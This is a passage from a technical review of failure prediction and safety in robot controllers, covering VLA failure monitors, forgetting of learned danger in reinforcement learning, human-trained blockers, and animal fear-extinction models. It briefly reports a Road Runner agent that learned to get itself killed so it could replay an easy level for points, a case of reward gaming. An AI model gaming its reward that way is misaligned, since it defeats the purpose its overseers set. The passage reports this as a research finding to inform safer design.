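Because failures on a physical robot are hard to collect, the team also trained a π0 probe entirely in simulation and used altered runs on the real arm only to set its threshold. The probe learned from many simulated examples what failure looks like in the activations, and the physical runs showed how high its scores normally went on the real arm. It reached an F-measure of 0.523 and an area of 0.410, compared with 0.478 and 0.228 for a probe trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real runs. Both F-measures are below the 0.732 achieved by predicting failure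 every time in the main test of π0 on the real arm.

Calibrating on altered runs doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, because later runs may not be exchangeable with them. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that performance may drop if the robot meets a kind of change that the altered runs didn't include.

### VLA-Scope and the kind of change

Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, treat recognising a change and predicting failure as separate problems. They altered ten simulated tabletop tasks in seven ways: background, camera position, wording, lighting, image noise, object layout and the robot's starting position. OpenVLA failed in 649 of the 1,400 altered runs, so an alarm at every altered scene would have interrupted 751 successful runs. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for layout changes to 77.5% for camera changes.

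Before the robot moves, a shift detector uses OpenVLA's representation of the opening image and the instruction to check whether they differ from the reference conditions. A classifier then identifies the kind of change. If the shift detector flags the input, a failure predictor starts scoring the run at the tenth action. It uses the kind of change, a running average of OpenVLA's activations compressed to 32 numbers, and 14 statistics about the robot's commands, such as how abruptly the movements change and how often the gripper switches.

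Every test used a task that was missing from the training data. The shift detector had an AUROC of 0.945, and the classifier identified the kind of change correctly 91% of the time. Across all 1,400 altered runs, the failure predictor's AUROC rose from 0.685 after ten actions to 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60, compared with 0.806 after 60 for the non-recurrent version of SAFE. All the runs were still in progress after 60 actions, so the outcome couldn't be inferred from run length.

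Predictions based only on the kind of change had an AUROC of 0.674 after 60 actions. The kind of change helps estimate the average risk, but it doesn't distinguish a layout change that ends well from one that ends badly. Predictions based only on statistics about the commands had an AUROC of 0.776. Removing the activations from the full system lowered its AUROC to 0.791, so the activations added information that neither the kind of change nor the command statistics captured.

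The two-part design can miss failures because it gives threat scores only to runs that the shift detector flags as altered. The detector missed 216 of the 1,400 altered inputs, and 45 of those runs went on to fail. It caught every camera change but only 61% of the layout changes. It checks only the start of a run, so it would miss a lamp that goes out halfway through. Unaltered runs that it correctly classifies as ordinary also get no threat score, even if they are about to fail.

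False alarms depend heavily on how the robot uses the score. With a threshold of 0.5, checking the score at the 60th action caught 70.7% of failures and gave false alarms in 12.5% of successful runs. Stopping the robot the first time the score crossed 0.5 would have caught 83.5% of failures by the 60th action but interrupted 50.7% of successful runs.

The training data for every test included all seven kinds of change, so the results only show how VLA-Scope handles a familiar kind of change on a new task. VLA-Scope wasn't tested on an eighth kind, which the classifier would have to assign to one of the seven it was trained on.

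### Which remedy suits which change

Engineers can train on more varied data, recalibrate or retrain on data from the robot's own workplace, or hand control to a person or a simpler controller. How well each works depends on what has changed:

| Change | Broader training | Local data | Handing over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue looks different | Helps if the engineer anticipated the new look | Helps | Helps if something flags the unfamiliar look |
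| The cue no longer means danger | Helps if the data include harmless signs | Helps after enough harmless encounters | Safe, but calls for help needlessly |
| Danger arrives without the cue | Helps only if the sensors detect some other warning | Helps after the first harm, with the same condition | Doesn't help, because nothing triggers it |
| The body or surroundings behave differently | Helps if the data include worn parts and varied floors | Helps | Helps if the robot detects the difference early enough |
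| A new policy reaches new states | Helps if the data include several policies | Helps after enough runs | Helps if someone supervises the first runs |

Of these remedies, only broader training can prepare a predictor before the robot meets the change, but it depends on what the engineer thought to include. It also can't restore information that the encoder discards. SAFECAST and VLA-Scope mostly test changes in how a scene or an instruction appears, so their results are weak evidence about signs that have lost their meaning or oil that appears without a sign.

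Local data can mean new calibration runs or new training examples. If brighter lights at the dock raise every threat score by 0.3, raising the threshold by 0.3 solves the problem. If the predictor now scores dry floors higher than wet ones, no threshold will work, and the engineer has to retrain at least part of the predictor.

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested how changed conditions affect failure prediction, using 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action (VLA) models on real robot arms. They trained a monitor on 15 runs of one task, then switched to another task and a different version of the policy without signaling the change to the monitor. The average AUROC of a monitor that never updated fell from 0.62 on the original task to 0.536 after the switch. Some of the monitors that Podolinsky and colleagues trained also exceeded their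 error limits on unseen tasks.

Jadhav and colleagues then kept most of the network fixed and refitted its last layer after every run, using only whether the run had succeeded. This raised the post-switch AUROC to 0.656. A monitor that restarted from scratch at exactly the right moment scored 0.613, so some of what the network had learned on the old task was still useful.

The improvement took time. In the first ten runs after a switch, the updated and frozen monitors both had an AUROC of about 0.53. By runs 21 to 30, the updated monitor had reached 0.71, while the frozen one was at 0.51. A warehouse operator might not want to wait 20 runs, particularly if failures cause damage. Updating also made predictions worse when nothing had changed, with an average AUROC of 0.56 on the original task compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor.

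In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues tested dimmer lights, recoloured objects, a moved camera and worn parts. Updating the last layer raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 in four of five sets of tests. A separate rule adjusted the threshold after successful runs and usually kept false alarms near the 10% target, but the false-alarm rate rose to 19–37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The team has not yet run the method live on a robot.

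Handing over control can limit the damage from a bad prediction if the alarm comes early enough. In *RESCUE*'s tests, each monitor raised its alarm too late for recovery in more than half of the runs where the alarm time could be compared with the last point at which recovery was possible. Mahato and Ren suggest sending their probe's score to a supervisor that could ask for help or switch to a tested stopping policy, but they didn't test this.

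A supervisor also needs to know what kind of problem to expect. If the alarm is for worn tyres, the supervisor should take over gently, because braking hard could start a slide. If it is for an unfamiliar orange cone, the robot can wait while someone checks the floor. If there is oil that the camera can't see, the robot may slide before it raises any alarm, so a low speed limit at the dock offers more protection than a supervisor waiting for an alarm.

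## How avoiding danger changes what the controller learns

Even if nothing at the dock changes, a working alarm changes the data the robot collects. A robot that avoids wet floors records fewer slides, and if it keeps training on recent data, it may stop predicting danger there. False alarms can also persist, because a robot that stops at every yellow sign never records that the floor behind most of them is dry.

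### How a careful robot forgets

Suppose the dock robot trains on its latest 100,000 decisions, which it keeps in a memory called a replay buffer. At ten decisions a second, the buffer holds less than three hours of driving. Once the robot has learned to avoid wet concrete, its records of sliding there drop out of the buffer within that time, and the training data no longer contains any examples that would teach it to stay off.

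A bigger buffer keeps the slides, but they make up very little of its data. In a year of eight-hour days the robot might make 72 million decisions, perhaps 200 of them just before a slide. Only about one in 1,400 random batches of 256 decisions would include any of those 200. Between those batches, the network keeps adjusting its weights to fit everything else. The same weights produce its output for wet concrete, so these adjustments can change that output too, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

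*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) showed how easily this happens to a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the total future reward of each possible action. In its toy game, Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the position, but a player who goes past 1 falls off the hill. A simple rule, going left above a certain point and right below it, solves the game. The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it began always going right and fell again.

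In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant failure rate. A large penalty for failing doesn't help for long, because the penalty disappears from the replay buffer along with the failures.

### A fear model with its own memory

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a few moves. When a catastrophe occurs, the software puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The fear radius is the number of states before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. Each training batch takes half its examples from the danger buffer, labelled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labelled 0. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical as long as catastrophes are rare.

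The fear model's output $F$ then lowers the value that the DQN learns for an action:

$$y_t=r_t+\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-\lambda F(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward, the maximum is the best future reward the DQN predicts, and $\lambda$, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the dock robot's DQN estimates the value of the direct route at 10 and a detour at 9. With fear scores of 0.8 and 0.05 and a fear factor of 2, the values become 8.4 and 8.9, and the robot takes the detour. If the DQN later forgets the slides and the robot drifts back towards the wet floor, the penalty starts a few moves before the next slide, so the DQN can relearn to avoid the floor without another slide.

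In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a longer radius, so the team used 20. With a short radius, some agents kept the pole up for millions of moves while others dropped it repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear score rose only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole.

Replaying the catastrophes more often without a fear model did no better than the plain DQN. So in these games, the agent needed a warning in the states leading up to a catastrophe as well as stored examples of the catastrophes themselves.

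The team also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the agent with a fear model earned more reward and lost fewer lives than the plain DQN. In *Seaquest*, it earned more reward but lost lives about as often. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the plain DQN scored nothing in several thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross. The gain is impressive, but it is weak evidence about forgetting because the plain DQN had learned nothing to forget.

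Equal sampling from the two buffers inflates the fear score, as it probably did in *LaND*. If only 1% of the states a robot meets belong in the danger buffer, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 1%. With 200 danger examples and batches of 256, each example would also appear in more than half of all batches, so the network could easily memorise the dock door in the background.

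### What the penalty can cost

Penalizing danger could make a robot worse at its job, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the best policy without the penalty spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states, then its average penalty is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the fear factor. The policy that is best under the penalty must score at least as well as this one after penalties, and removing its penalties can only raise its score. It therefore loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ of average reward. With a fear factor of 0.5 and 1% of the time in danger states, the loss is at most 0.005.

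The proof assumes that good policies rarely enter danger states. But a robot that hands parcels to a worker spends most of its useful time within a few moves of hitting someone. If $\varepsilon$, the fraction of time the best policy spends in danger, is 0.6, a fear factor of 0.5 allows a loss of 0.3, and the robot might learn to avoid the worker altogether. With the fear factor of 40 used in Adventure Seeker, the limit on the loss is meaningless once the best policy spends more than 2.5% of its time in danger, because no policy can lose more than 1.

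Lipton and colleagues' closing example has this difficulty. A robot barber gets better feedback for a closer shave, but a shave slightly closer than the best one causes an injury. Even an excellent barber works with the razor a fraction of a second from a cut. A longer fear radius gives earlier warning but makes the problem worse, because more of the robot's ordinary work then counts as dangerous.

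The theorem also bounds only the lost reward, not the number of catastrophes, and it assumes an accurate fear model. A second theorem shows that the loss caused by the fear model's errors shrinks as examples accumulate, but the appendix adds a term to account for the different states the agent reaches as its policy changes.

### Pong with learning switched off

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) directly tested whether continued learning brings old mistakes back. A person watches a new agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocks every catastrophic move. A network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person and then takes over the blocking. For *Pong*, the researchers defined a catastrophe as the paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen.

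After the supervised period, a comparison agent received penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them. Although the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a game, its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

There were two likely explanations. The agent picks its moves partly at random, so it might stumble into the forbidden zone now and then, or it might be forgetting. The team took an agent under the Blocker's supervision and counted how many catastrophes it attempted per episode:

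| How the agent picks its move | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random move selection while the agent kept learning didn't lower the catastrophe rate. Switching off learning lowered it whether or not the agent still chose moves at random, and eliminated catastrophes when it didn't. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

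This is good evidence that continued training causes the relapses, but weaker evidence that a shortage of recent failures does, because switching off learning stops the weights from drifting for any reason. Testing whether the shortage is the cause would require another agent that kept learning with a steady supply of old failures. Freezing the policy is also a poor remedy for a robot whose tyres wear and whose routes change.

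### Whether newer methods forget less

Engineers can freeze the safety model, as with the Blocker, so that it can't forget what it has learned while the policy goes on learning. The policy can still find situations that the model misjudges. In *Pong* the Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone, including those of an agent that the team had previously rewarded for entering it. In *Road Runner*, where losing a life on the first level was the catastrophe, an early version failed. After 16 million frames the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it, so that it could replay an easy level for more points. That position was presumably missing from the Blocker's training data. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

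Another approach limits how far training may change the policy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight $\theta_i$ was to an old task and penalises changes to it:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $F_i$ is the importance of the weight (not a fear score), and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, found that a simulated running robot trained with EWC exceeded its speed limit to earn more reward. They therefore subtracted a penalty for speeding from the reward and called the result Safe EWC.

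A larger study followed. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, repeatedly removed and restored the legs of simulated robots while they learned. These are some of the results for a two-legged runner:

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Speeding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (standard reinforcement learning) | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
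| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| PPO with replay of old experience | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| CPO (a method with a safety constraint) | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

Forgetting here means the reward lost when an old condition returns, relative to what the agent had gained by training in it. Replay had the least forgetting, but its agent barely learned to run, so it was too slow to break the speed limit. Replay also ran out of memory on the study's other two benchmarks. EWC alone left forgetting unchanged and did little to reduce speeding.

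The clearest sign that a controller can forget how to avoid danger came from a simulated arm that had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. Although the rule about the mug never changed, CPO's violations rose sharply when the task switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. Safe EWC showed no such rise, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so it may have avoided some violations simply by doing less. Coursey and colleagues conclude that none of the eight methods they tested solves the problem.

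Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, replace EWC's penalty with a hard limit. Their software lists every state in which some action is unsafe, then computes a range for each weight within which the network provably still picks a safe action in all of those states. After every update it moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge. The team trained agents to cross a small frozen lake, retrained them on a lake with the holes elsewhere, and put them back on the first one:

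| Retraining method | Safe choices in critical states of the old lake | Safe trips on the old lake | Success on the new lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Forgetting the correct action in 12% of the critical states was enough to make 90% of the trips fail. SafeAdapt's guarantee is the strongest of any method here, but it covers only the old task and requires a complete list of the unsafe state-action pairs. Nobody could write that list for camera images of a loading dock. Anisimov and colleagues also warn that a filter which blocks unsafe actions may mask forgetting. If the dock robot's policy stops avoiding danger while a good filter blocks its unsafe actions, the staff may notice only when the filter fails.

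Keeping old failures is still common. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a safety critic for a simulated four-legged robot from separate safe and unsafe buffers, much as Lipton and colleagues did, and draw a fixed share of each batch from each buffer. Under noise and pushes, the robot fell less often with their complete system than with competing methods. Their main experiments don't compare two buffers with one, so they don't show how much of the gain came from keeping old failures. Of the prediction horizons they tested for the critic, half a second worked best overall, and a full second tended to make the robot overcautious.

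Records of failures take up little storage, so it makes sense to keep them. There is little evidence that keeping them is enough to prevent forgetting, and no experiment here followed a physical robot long enough to test this.

### What an alarm hides

A memory that permanently stores every danger also keeps false alarms. If someone resurfaces the dock floor, the danger buffer still contains records of the robot sliding there, and the safe buffer gets no new examples because the robot stays away.

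The way the software records a stop can change what the predictor learns. Suppose the predictor scores the yellow sign at 0.9, the robot stops whenever the score exceeds 0.3, and the score follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.3. If the software records each stop as a harmless encounter, the score falls to 0.22 after four stops, and the robot then drives past the sign even when the floor is wet. If the software records each stop as a slide prevented, the score climbs towards 1, even if the robot would not have slid. If it leaves the stops out, the score stays at 0.9 indefinitely.

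A safety critic avoids the mislabelling because it scores actions, and braking was harmless. But it then has no data on what would have happened if the robot had kept driving. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic whose buffer holds only the actions of a safety policy, which might never touch a bag. The critic therefore rarely learns what would happen if the robot dragged the bag along the table, although it will have to judge such actions in use. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a safety policy trained beforehand corrects a policy that has just started learning, so most of the early data record the safety policy's actions. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the proposed and the executed action. An engineer could use such a log to count the overrides,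 but not to find out how the rejected actions would have ended.

The missing outcomes also distort the statistics. Suppose the robot approaches the dock 1,000 times and stops for an alarm on 200 of them. Without the alarm, 60 of those 200 approaches would have ended in a slide. The robot completes the other 800 and slides on eight. The slide rate in the log is therefore 1%, but without the alarm it would have been 6.8% (68 in 1,000). The log also contains no evidence that the other 140 stops were needless.

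*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where it is called selective labels. After a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome, so a model tested only on those patients can look better or worse than it is.

Training a robot only to avoid interventions doesn't ensure that it does its job. A robot that never enters the dock triggers no alarms there but also delivers no parcels. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) makes the more general point that many policies avoid interventions equally well, and uses an earlier policy to choose among them.

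### Recovering the missing outcomes

Only simulation can try both braking and driving on from exactly the same moment. *SAC-Loco* (2025) saves the states from the last 150 steps before a legged robot fails, restarts the robot from each one under a recovery policy, and labels that state by whether the robot recovers. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that a simulator can supply the outcome from information hidden from the robot, while in the real world engineers have to approximate the outcome with object trackers, touch signals or occasional labels.

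Once the simulator is built, running another trial takes almost no effort, but any errors in the simulator carry over into the labels. If it gives wet concrete the grip of dry concrete, it will label every justified stop at the dock a false alarm. Saunders and colleagues add that nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

In a supervised trial, the robot keeps driving after an alarm while a person stands ready to stop it. This tests the real floor, but it can cause the harm the alarm was meant to prevent. If the robot drove on at 20 of the 200 alarms in the example, the staff should expect about six slides. Six slides in 20 trials would be consistent with a true slide rate of about 12% to 54%. The staff would also have to pick the 20 alarms at random, because choosing alarms that look harmless would make the alarm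 seem worse than it is.

Precautions taken during a trial also bias its results. At 0.3 metres per second the robot can stop within about 3 centimetres even on the wet floor, so a slow trial reveals little about driving at full speed. If the supervisor steps in, what would have happened is again unknown, and the log records only the supervisor's opinion. Such trials suit foam pallets and empty aisles, but they should never be run where a person could be harmed.

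Having people label the stops avoids the physical risk. A person reviews each stop, either on the spot or on video, and judges what would have happened if the robot hadn't stopped. These judgements can be systematically wrong because people label what looks dangerous, so they will also miss a film of oil that doesn't show up on camera. Checking the floor itself is more reliable than watching the video, but it takes longer.

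Saunders and colleagues estimate the labelling labour by multiplying the time per label by the number of observations for each catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. For *Pong* that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it made roughly 100,000 observations for each catastrophe it attempted, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Labelling therefore takes less time while the robot still makes frequent mistakes, and Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that run into many catastrophes early on, possibly in simulation.

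## Why extinguished fear returns

A learner may not permanently lose its alarm at a cue, even after meeting it many times without harm. In animals, threat responses that fade through this kind of exposure, called extinction, often return without any new pairing of cue and harm. Psychologists have studied this closely because exposure therapy for anxiety relies on extinction, and patients often relapse.

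In the standard experiment, researchers play a tone to a rat several times and end each tone with a mild shock to the feet. The rat soon freezes whenever it hears the tone, and researchers usually measure its fear by the share of time it spends motionless. They then play the tone without the shock until the freezing declines, and test the rat with the tone again later.

### Renewal, spontaneous recovery and reinstatement

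Renewal is the return of fear outside the extinction context. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, Charles, Moriarty and colleagues (2025) gave 32 rats five tone-shock pairings in one chamber. For extinction, the rats then had four daily sessions of 15 tones without shock in another chamber with a different smell, floor and lighting. Half started these sessions the next day and half after 27 days. On the first test tone, 30 of the 32 rats froze more in the original chamber than in the extinction chamber, and the delay made no significant difference.

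The team had also let the rats spend time in the original chamber without tones or shocks, because the chamber itself might have frightened them. In a second experiment, the team tested 32 other rats in a familiar third chamber where they had never received a shock. On the first tone, 29 of them froze more there than in the extinction chamber. In both experiments, the difference had disappeared by the fourth tone.

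Spontaneous recovery needs only time. In *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, Quirk (2002) gave rats seven tone-shock pairings, extinguished the freezing response in the same chamber and tested groups of rats after delays of up to 14 days. Freezing increased with the delay and had returned completely by day 10. When Quirk extinguished it again, it faded faster than the first time.

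Spontaneous recovery is harder to summarise in people. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 242 articles for *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* and found the methods too varied to pool the results. Most experiments waited about 24 hours before the test, and the researchers suggest this delay may give the strongest effects. That is hard to reconcile with Quirk's rats, whose fear kept growing for days.

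Reinstatement is the return of extinguished fear after a new encounter with the harm, without the cue that used to predict it. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Gershman and colleagues in which rats had three tone-shock pairings and, a day later, heard 24 tones without shock. The next day they received two shocks with no tone. When they heard the tone again the day after, they froze more than they had at the end of extinction.

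According to a review by Bouton (2006), the extra shocks don't reinstate fear of the cue if they occur in an unrelated context. Fear also doesn't return if the animal afterwards spends a long time in the shock context without further shocks.

### Half the threat behind a safety signal

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, introduced earlier to explain how cues gain strength, also applies to extinction. Under this rule, extinction erases the learned fear completely only if the learner ignores its surroundings.

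Suppose a cue has a strength of 1 and the learner meets it without harm in a neutral new context. The cue and the context both have a learning rate of 0.25, so after each trial both strengths fall by a quarter of the total prediction:

| Safe trials | Cue | Context | Total prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | −0.4375 | 0.125 |
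| Many | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Once the total prediction reaches zero, there is no prediction error, so further safe trials in this context change nothing. The context has become a safety signal that cancels the cue's remaining threat prediction. In a different, neutral context, the cue still predicts 0.5.

If the cue's learning rate is $\alpha_c$ and the context's is $\alpha_x$, the cue keeps a fraction $\alpha_x/(\alpha_c+\alpha_x)$ of its strength after extinction. If the cue's rate is three times the context's, for example, the cue keeps only a quarter of its strength.

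### The extensions by Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones

Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) started from this version of the rule and added parts to reproduce other results in simulation:

| Part of the model | What it explains |
|---|---|
| The context counts as a cue, and a negative total prediction counts as zero | Simple renewal and reinstatement |
| Each combination of cue and context has its own strength | Renewal that depends on which cue the animal met in which context |
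| Negative strengths decay over time, but positive ones don't | Spontaneous recovery |
| Learning about a cue slows as it becomes familiar | Slow learning about a cue the animal already knew to be harmless |
| Cues compete for attention, and the best predictors gain it | Less return of fear after gradual extinction |

Reinstatement follows from the strengths in the example. When a shock comes without the cue in the extinction context, the context's strength of −0.5 is treated as a prediction of zero, so the error is 1 and the strength rises by 0.25. A second shock raises it to zero, so it no longer cancels the cue's remaining 0.5. The shocks change the strength of only the context where they occur, as Bouton's review would suggest.

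To model spontaneous recovery, suppose negative strengths shrink by 1% at each time step. After 100 steps the context's strength has gone from −0.5 to about −0.18, so the cue and context together predict 0.32. An experiment by Hendersen provides separate evidence for this uneven forgetting. A safety signal reduced fear less after 35 days than after one day, while fear of the threatening cue on its own didn't change.

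This decay can't explain every case of recovery. When two cues are extinguished in the same context at different times, the one extinguished earlier can recover more, but a fading context would affect both equally. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones suggest that extinction also creates inhibition specific to each cue, but they tried this only in a preliminary simulation.

Combining the cue and context strengths also makes the simulated animal less afraid as soon as it leaves the place where it learned the threat. This is a drawback because rats usually fear a newly learned cue about as much in other places.

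Under the rule, extinction in several contexts should also weaken the original memory further. Extinction in one context leaves the cue at 0.5. A second neutral context restores the prediction error and lowers the cue to 0.25, and a third lowers it to 0.125. Experiments support the direction of this effect, since animals showed less renewal after extinction in three contexts than after extinction in one. Two cues can also be extinguished separately and then presented together, so that their combined threat exceeds the context's inhibition. This also reduces later fear, but in one experiment combining three cues gave less protection than combining two, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

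Charles and colleagues tested the central assumption that the extinction context becomes a safety signal. They paired a new click with shock in a third chamber, then played it in the extinction chamber and the original one. A general safety signal should have reduced freezing to the click in the extinction chamber, but the rats froze about equally in both chambers. A study of 32 rats could miss a small effect, and Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones cite experiments that did detect inhibition by the context. Charles and colleagues conclude that the context instead signals that one particular cue is safe there. The combined strengths could represent this, but in those simulations the context also becomes inhibitory by itself.

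### Old situation or new one

In latent-cause accounts, extinction is partly a classification problem. The learner assumes that hidden situations, called latent causes, produce what it observes, and it must infer which one it is in. If the tones suddenly stop coming with shocks, it may infer that it has entered a new, safe situation. It then learns about that situation and leaves its memory of the dangerous one intact.

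In Song and colleagues' model, the learner estimates how likely each situation is before it observes the current trial. An old situation gets a weight of $\sum_j e^{-k(t-t_j)}+b$, where $t$ is the present, the $t_j$ are the times of earlier trials assigned to that situation, $k$ sets how fast their influence fades and $b$ is a small baseline. A new situation gets a fixed weight $\alpha$. The learner then multiplies each weight by how well that situation predicts the current tone and shock.

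With the study's learning rates, three tone-shock pairings raise the expected chance of a shock in the dangerous situation from 0.05 to about 0.79. A tone without a shock is then about three times as likely in a new situation as in the old one. If the rat had considered the old situation twice as likely as a new one beforehand, it would now put the chance of a new one at about 61%. If it assigns the trial to the new situation, the expected chance of a shock in the old one stays at 0.79. Otherwise that chance falls to 0.64, and 24 such trials would bring it below 0.01.

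In the model, fear returns in all the cases Song and colleagues simulated because belief in the dangerous situation returns. A day after extinction, the safe trials are still the most recent, so the safe situation seems more likely. After 30 days, the recency terms have faded and both situations have the same baseline $b$. A shock delivered on its own is direct evidence that the dangerous situation is back.

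This account implies that safe trials should start gradually, so that the learner keeps assigning them to the old situation. Gershman and colleagues had tested this with two further groups of rats, which received five shocks during the 24 extinction tones:

| Procedure | Tones with a shock | Change in freezing at the later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Increased |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 | Little change |
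| Gradual reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15 | Increased |

The changes are relative to the last four extinction tones. The reverse group is a strong control because only one of its five shocks was timed differently from the gradual group's, on tone 13 instead of tone 3. Fear returned in the reverse group but not in the gradual group, so the benefit can't come simply from receiving some shocks during extinction.

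A day after extinction, the gradual group froze more than the standard group, which had not yet shown significant recovery. The advantage of gradual extinction appeared at the 30-day test and after reminder shocks. In a later experiment with people, less fear returned after gradual extinction as measured by startle responses, but not by skin conductance or how strongly people expected a shock.

The original latent-cause model could not explain the difference between the gradual and reverse groups. Song and colleagues had to give recent trials more weight and assume that, between sessions, the learner commits to the most probable explanation. If the learner slightly prefers an explanation with one situation over an explanation with two at the end of extinction, or the reverse, that preference then becomes a certainty. They also assumed that rats tend to repeat their last response. With these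 changes, the model ranks the three procedures correctly, but it predicts that fear will fall in the gradual group and stay level in the reverse group, which the rats didn't show.

Song and colleagues searched systematically for the parameter values that best matched the rat data, so the correct ranking supports the model only modestly. A better test would be the model's new prediction that running extinction, reminder shocks and the final test close together should reduce the return of fear in the reverse group, because the learner has less time to commit.

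Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones explain the same rat results without hidden situations. In their simulations, occasional early shocks keep attention on the cue, so the cue loses more strength and the context gains less inhibition. In the reverse group, the later shocks come after the context has become inhibitory. The success of gradual extinction therefore doesn't show which account is right.

### Competing memories of threat and safety

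Another possibility is to store threat and safety separately. In the Morén-Balkenius model, described earlier, the amygdala unit's threat weights can rise but never fall. An orbitofrontal unit learns to subtract threat that no longer materialises. In a common form of the model, the output is $E=\sum_j A_j-\sum_j O_j$, where $A_j$ and $O_j$ are the amygdala and orbitofrontal responses to input $j$. The inhibitory weight for input $i$ changes by

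$$\Delta W_i=\beta S_i(E-R)$$

where $S_i$ is the input's intensity, $R$ is the harm received and $\beta$ is the learning rate. Inhibition grows when the output exceeds the harm and shrinks when the harm exceeds the output.

Suppose the orbitofrontal unit receives the cue and the context at equal intensity, and the cue's threat weight is 1. Extinction gives each input an inhibitory weight of 0.5. Outside the context, only the cue's inhibition remains, so the output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as in the Rescorla-Wagner example. But here the threat weight is still 1, so the response would return in full if all the inhibition disappeared. These basic equations include no decay, so they don't produce spontaneous recovery. They wouldn't produce renewal either if the orbitofrontal unit received only the cue.

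*A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (Rajagopal and Polk, 2024) describes ConFER, a model built from findings about the brain's fear circuits. ConFER also keeps the threat memory intact. It has one population of amygdala neurons for threat and another for reward and safety. A shock strengthens the links from the cue and the context to a group of threat neurons, and the cue's link grows faster. During extinction, the model picks a group of safety neurons for that cue and strengthens only their link with the context, leaving the cue's link to the threat neurons unchanged.

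The difference in activity between the two populations determines the fear response. In a different context, nothing activates the safety neurons, so fear returns. Spontaneous recovery occurs because links from contexts decay while links from cues don't. The safety neurons also respond only when their own cue is present, so the extinction context wouldn't protect against a new cue. This agrees with the click test by Charles and colleagues.

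In ConFER, fear returns over 21 simulated days, much as it did in Quirk's rats, but this match was built in because Rajagopal and Polk chose the decay rate so that the context links would vanish in about that time. Extinguishing fear in the model takes 36 safe trials in the original context and only 21 in a new one, whereas Charles and colleagues note that rats often respond about the same in either place.

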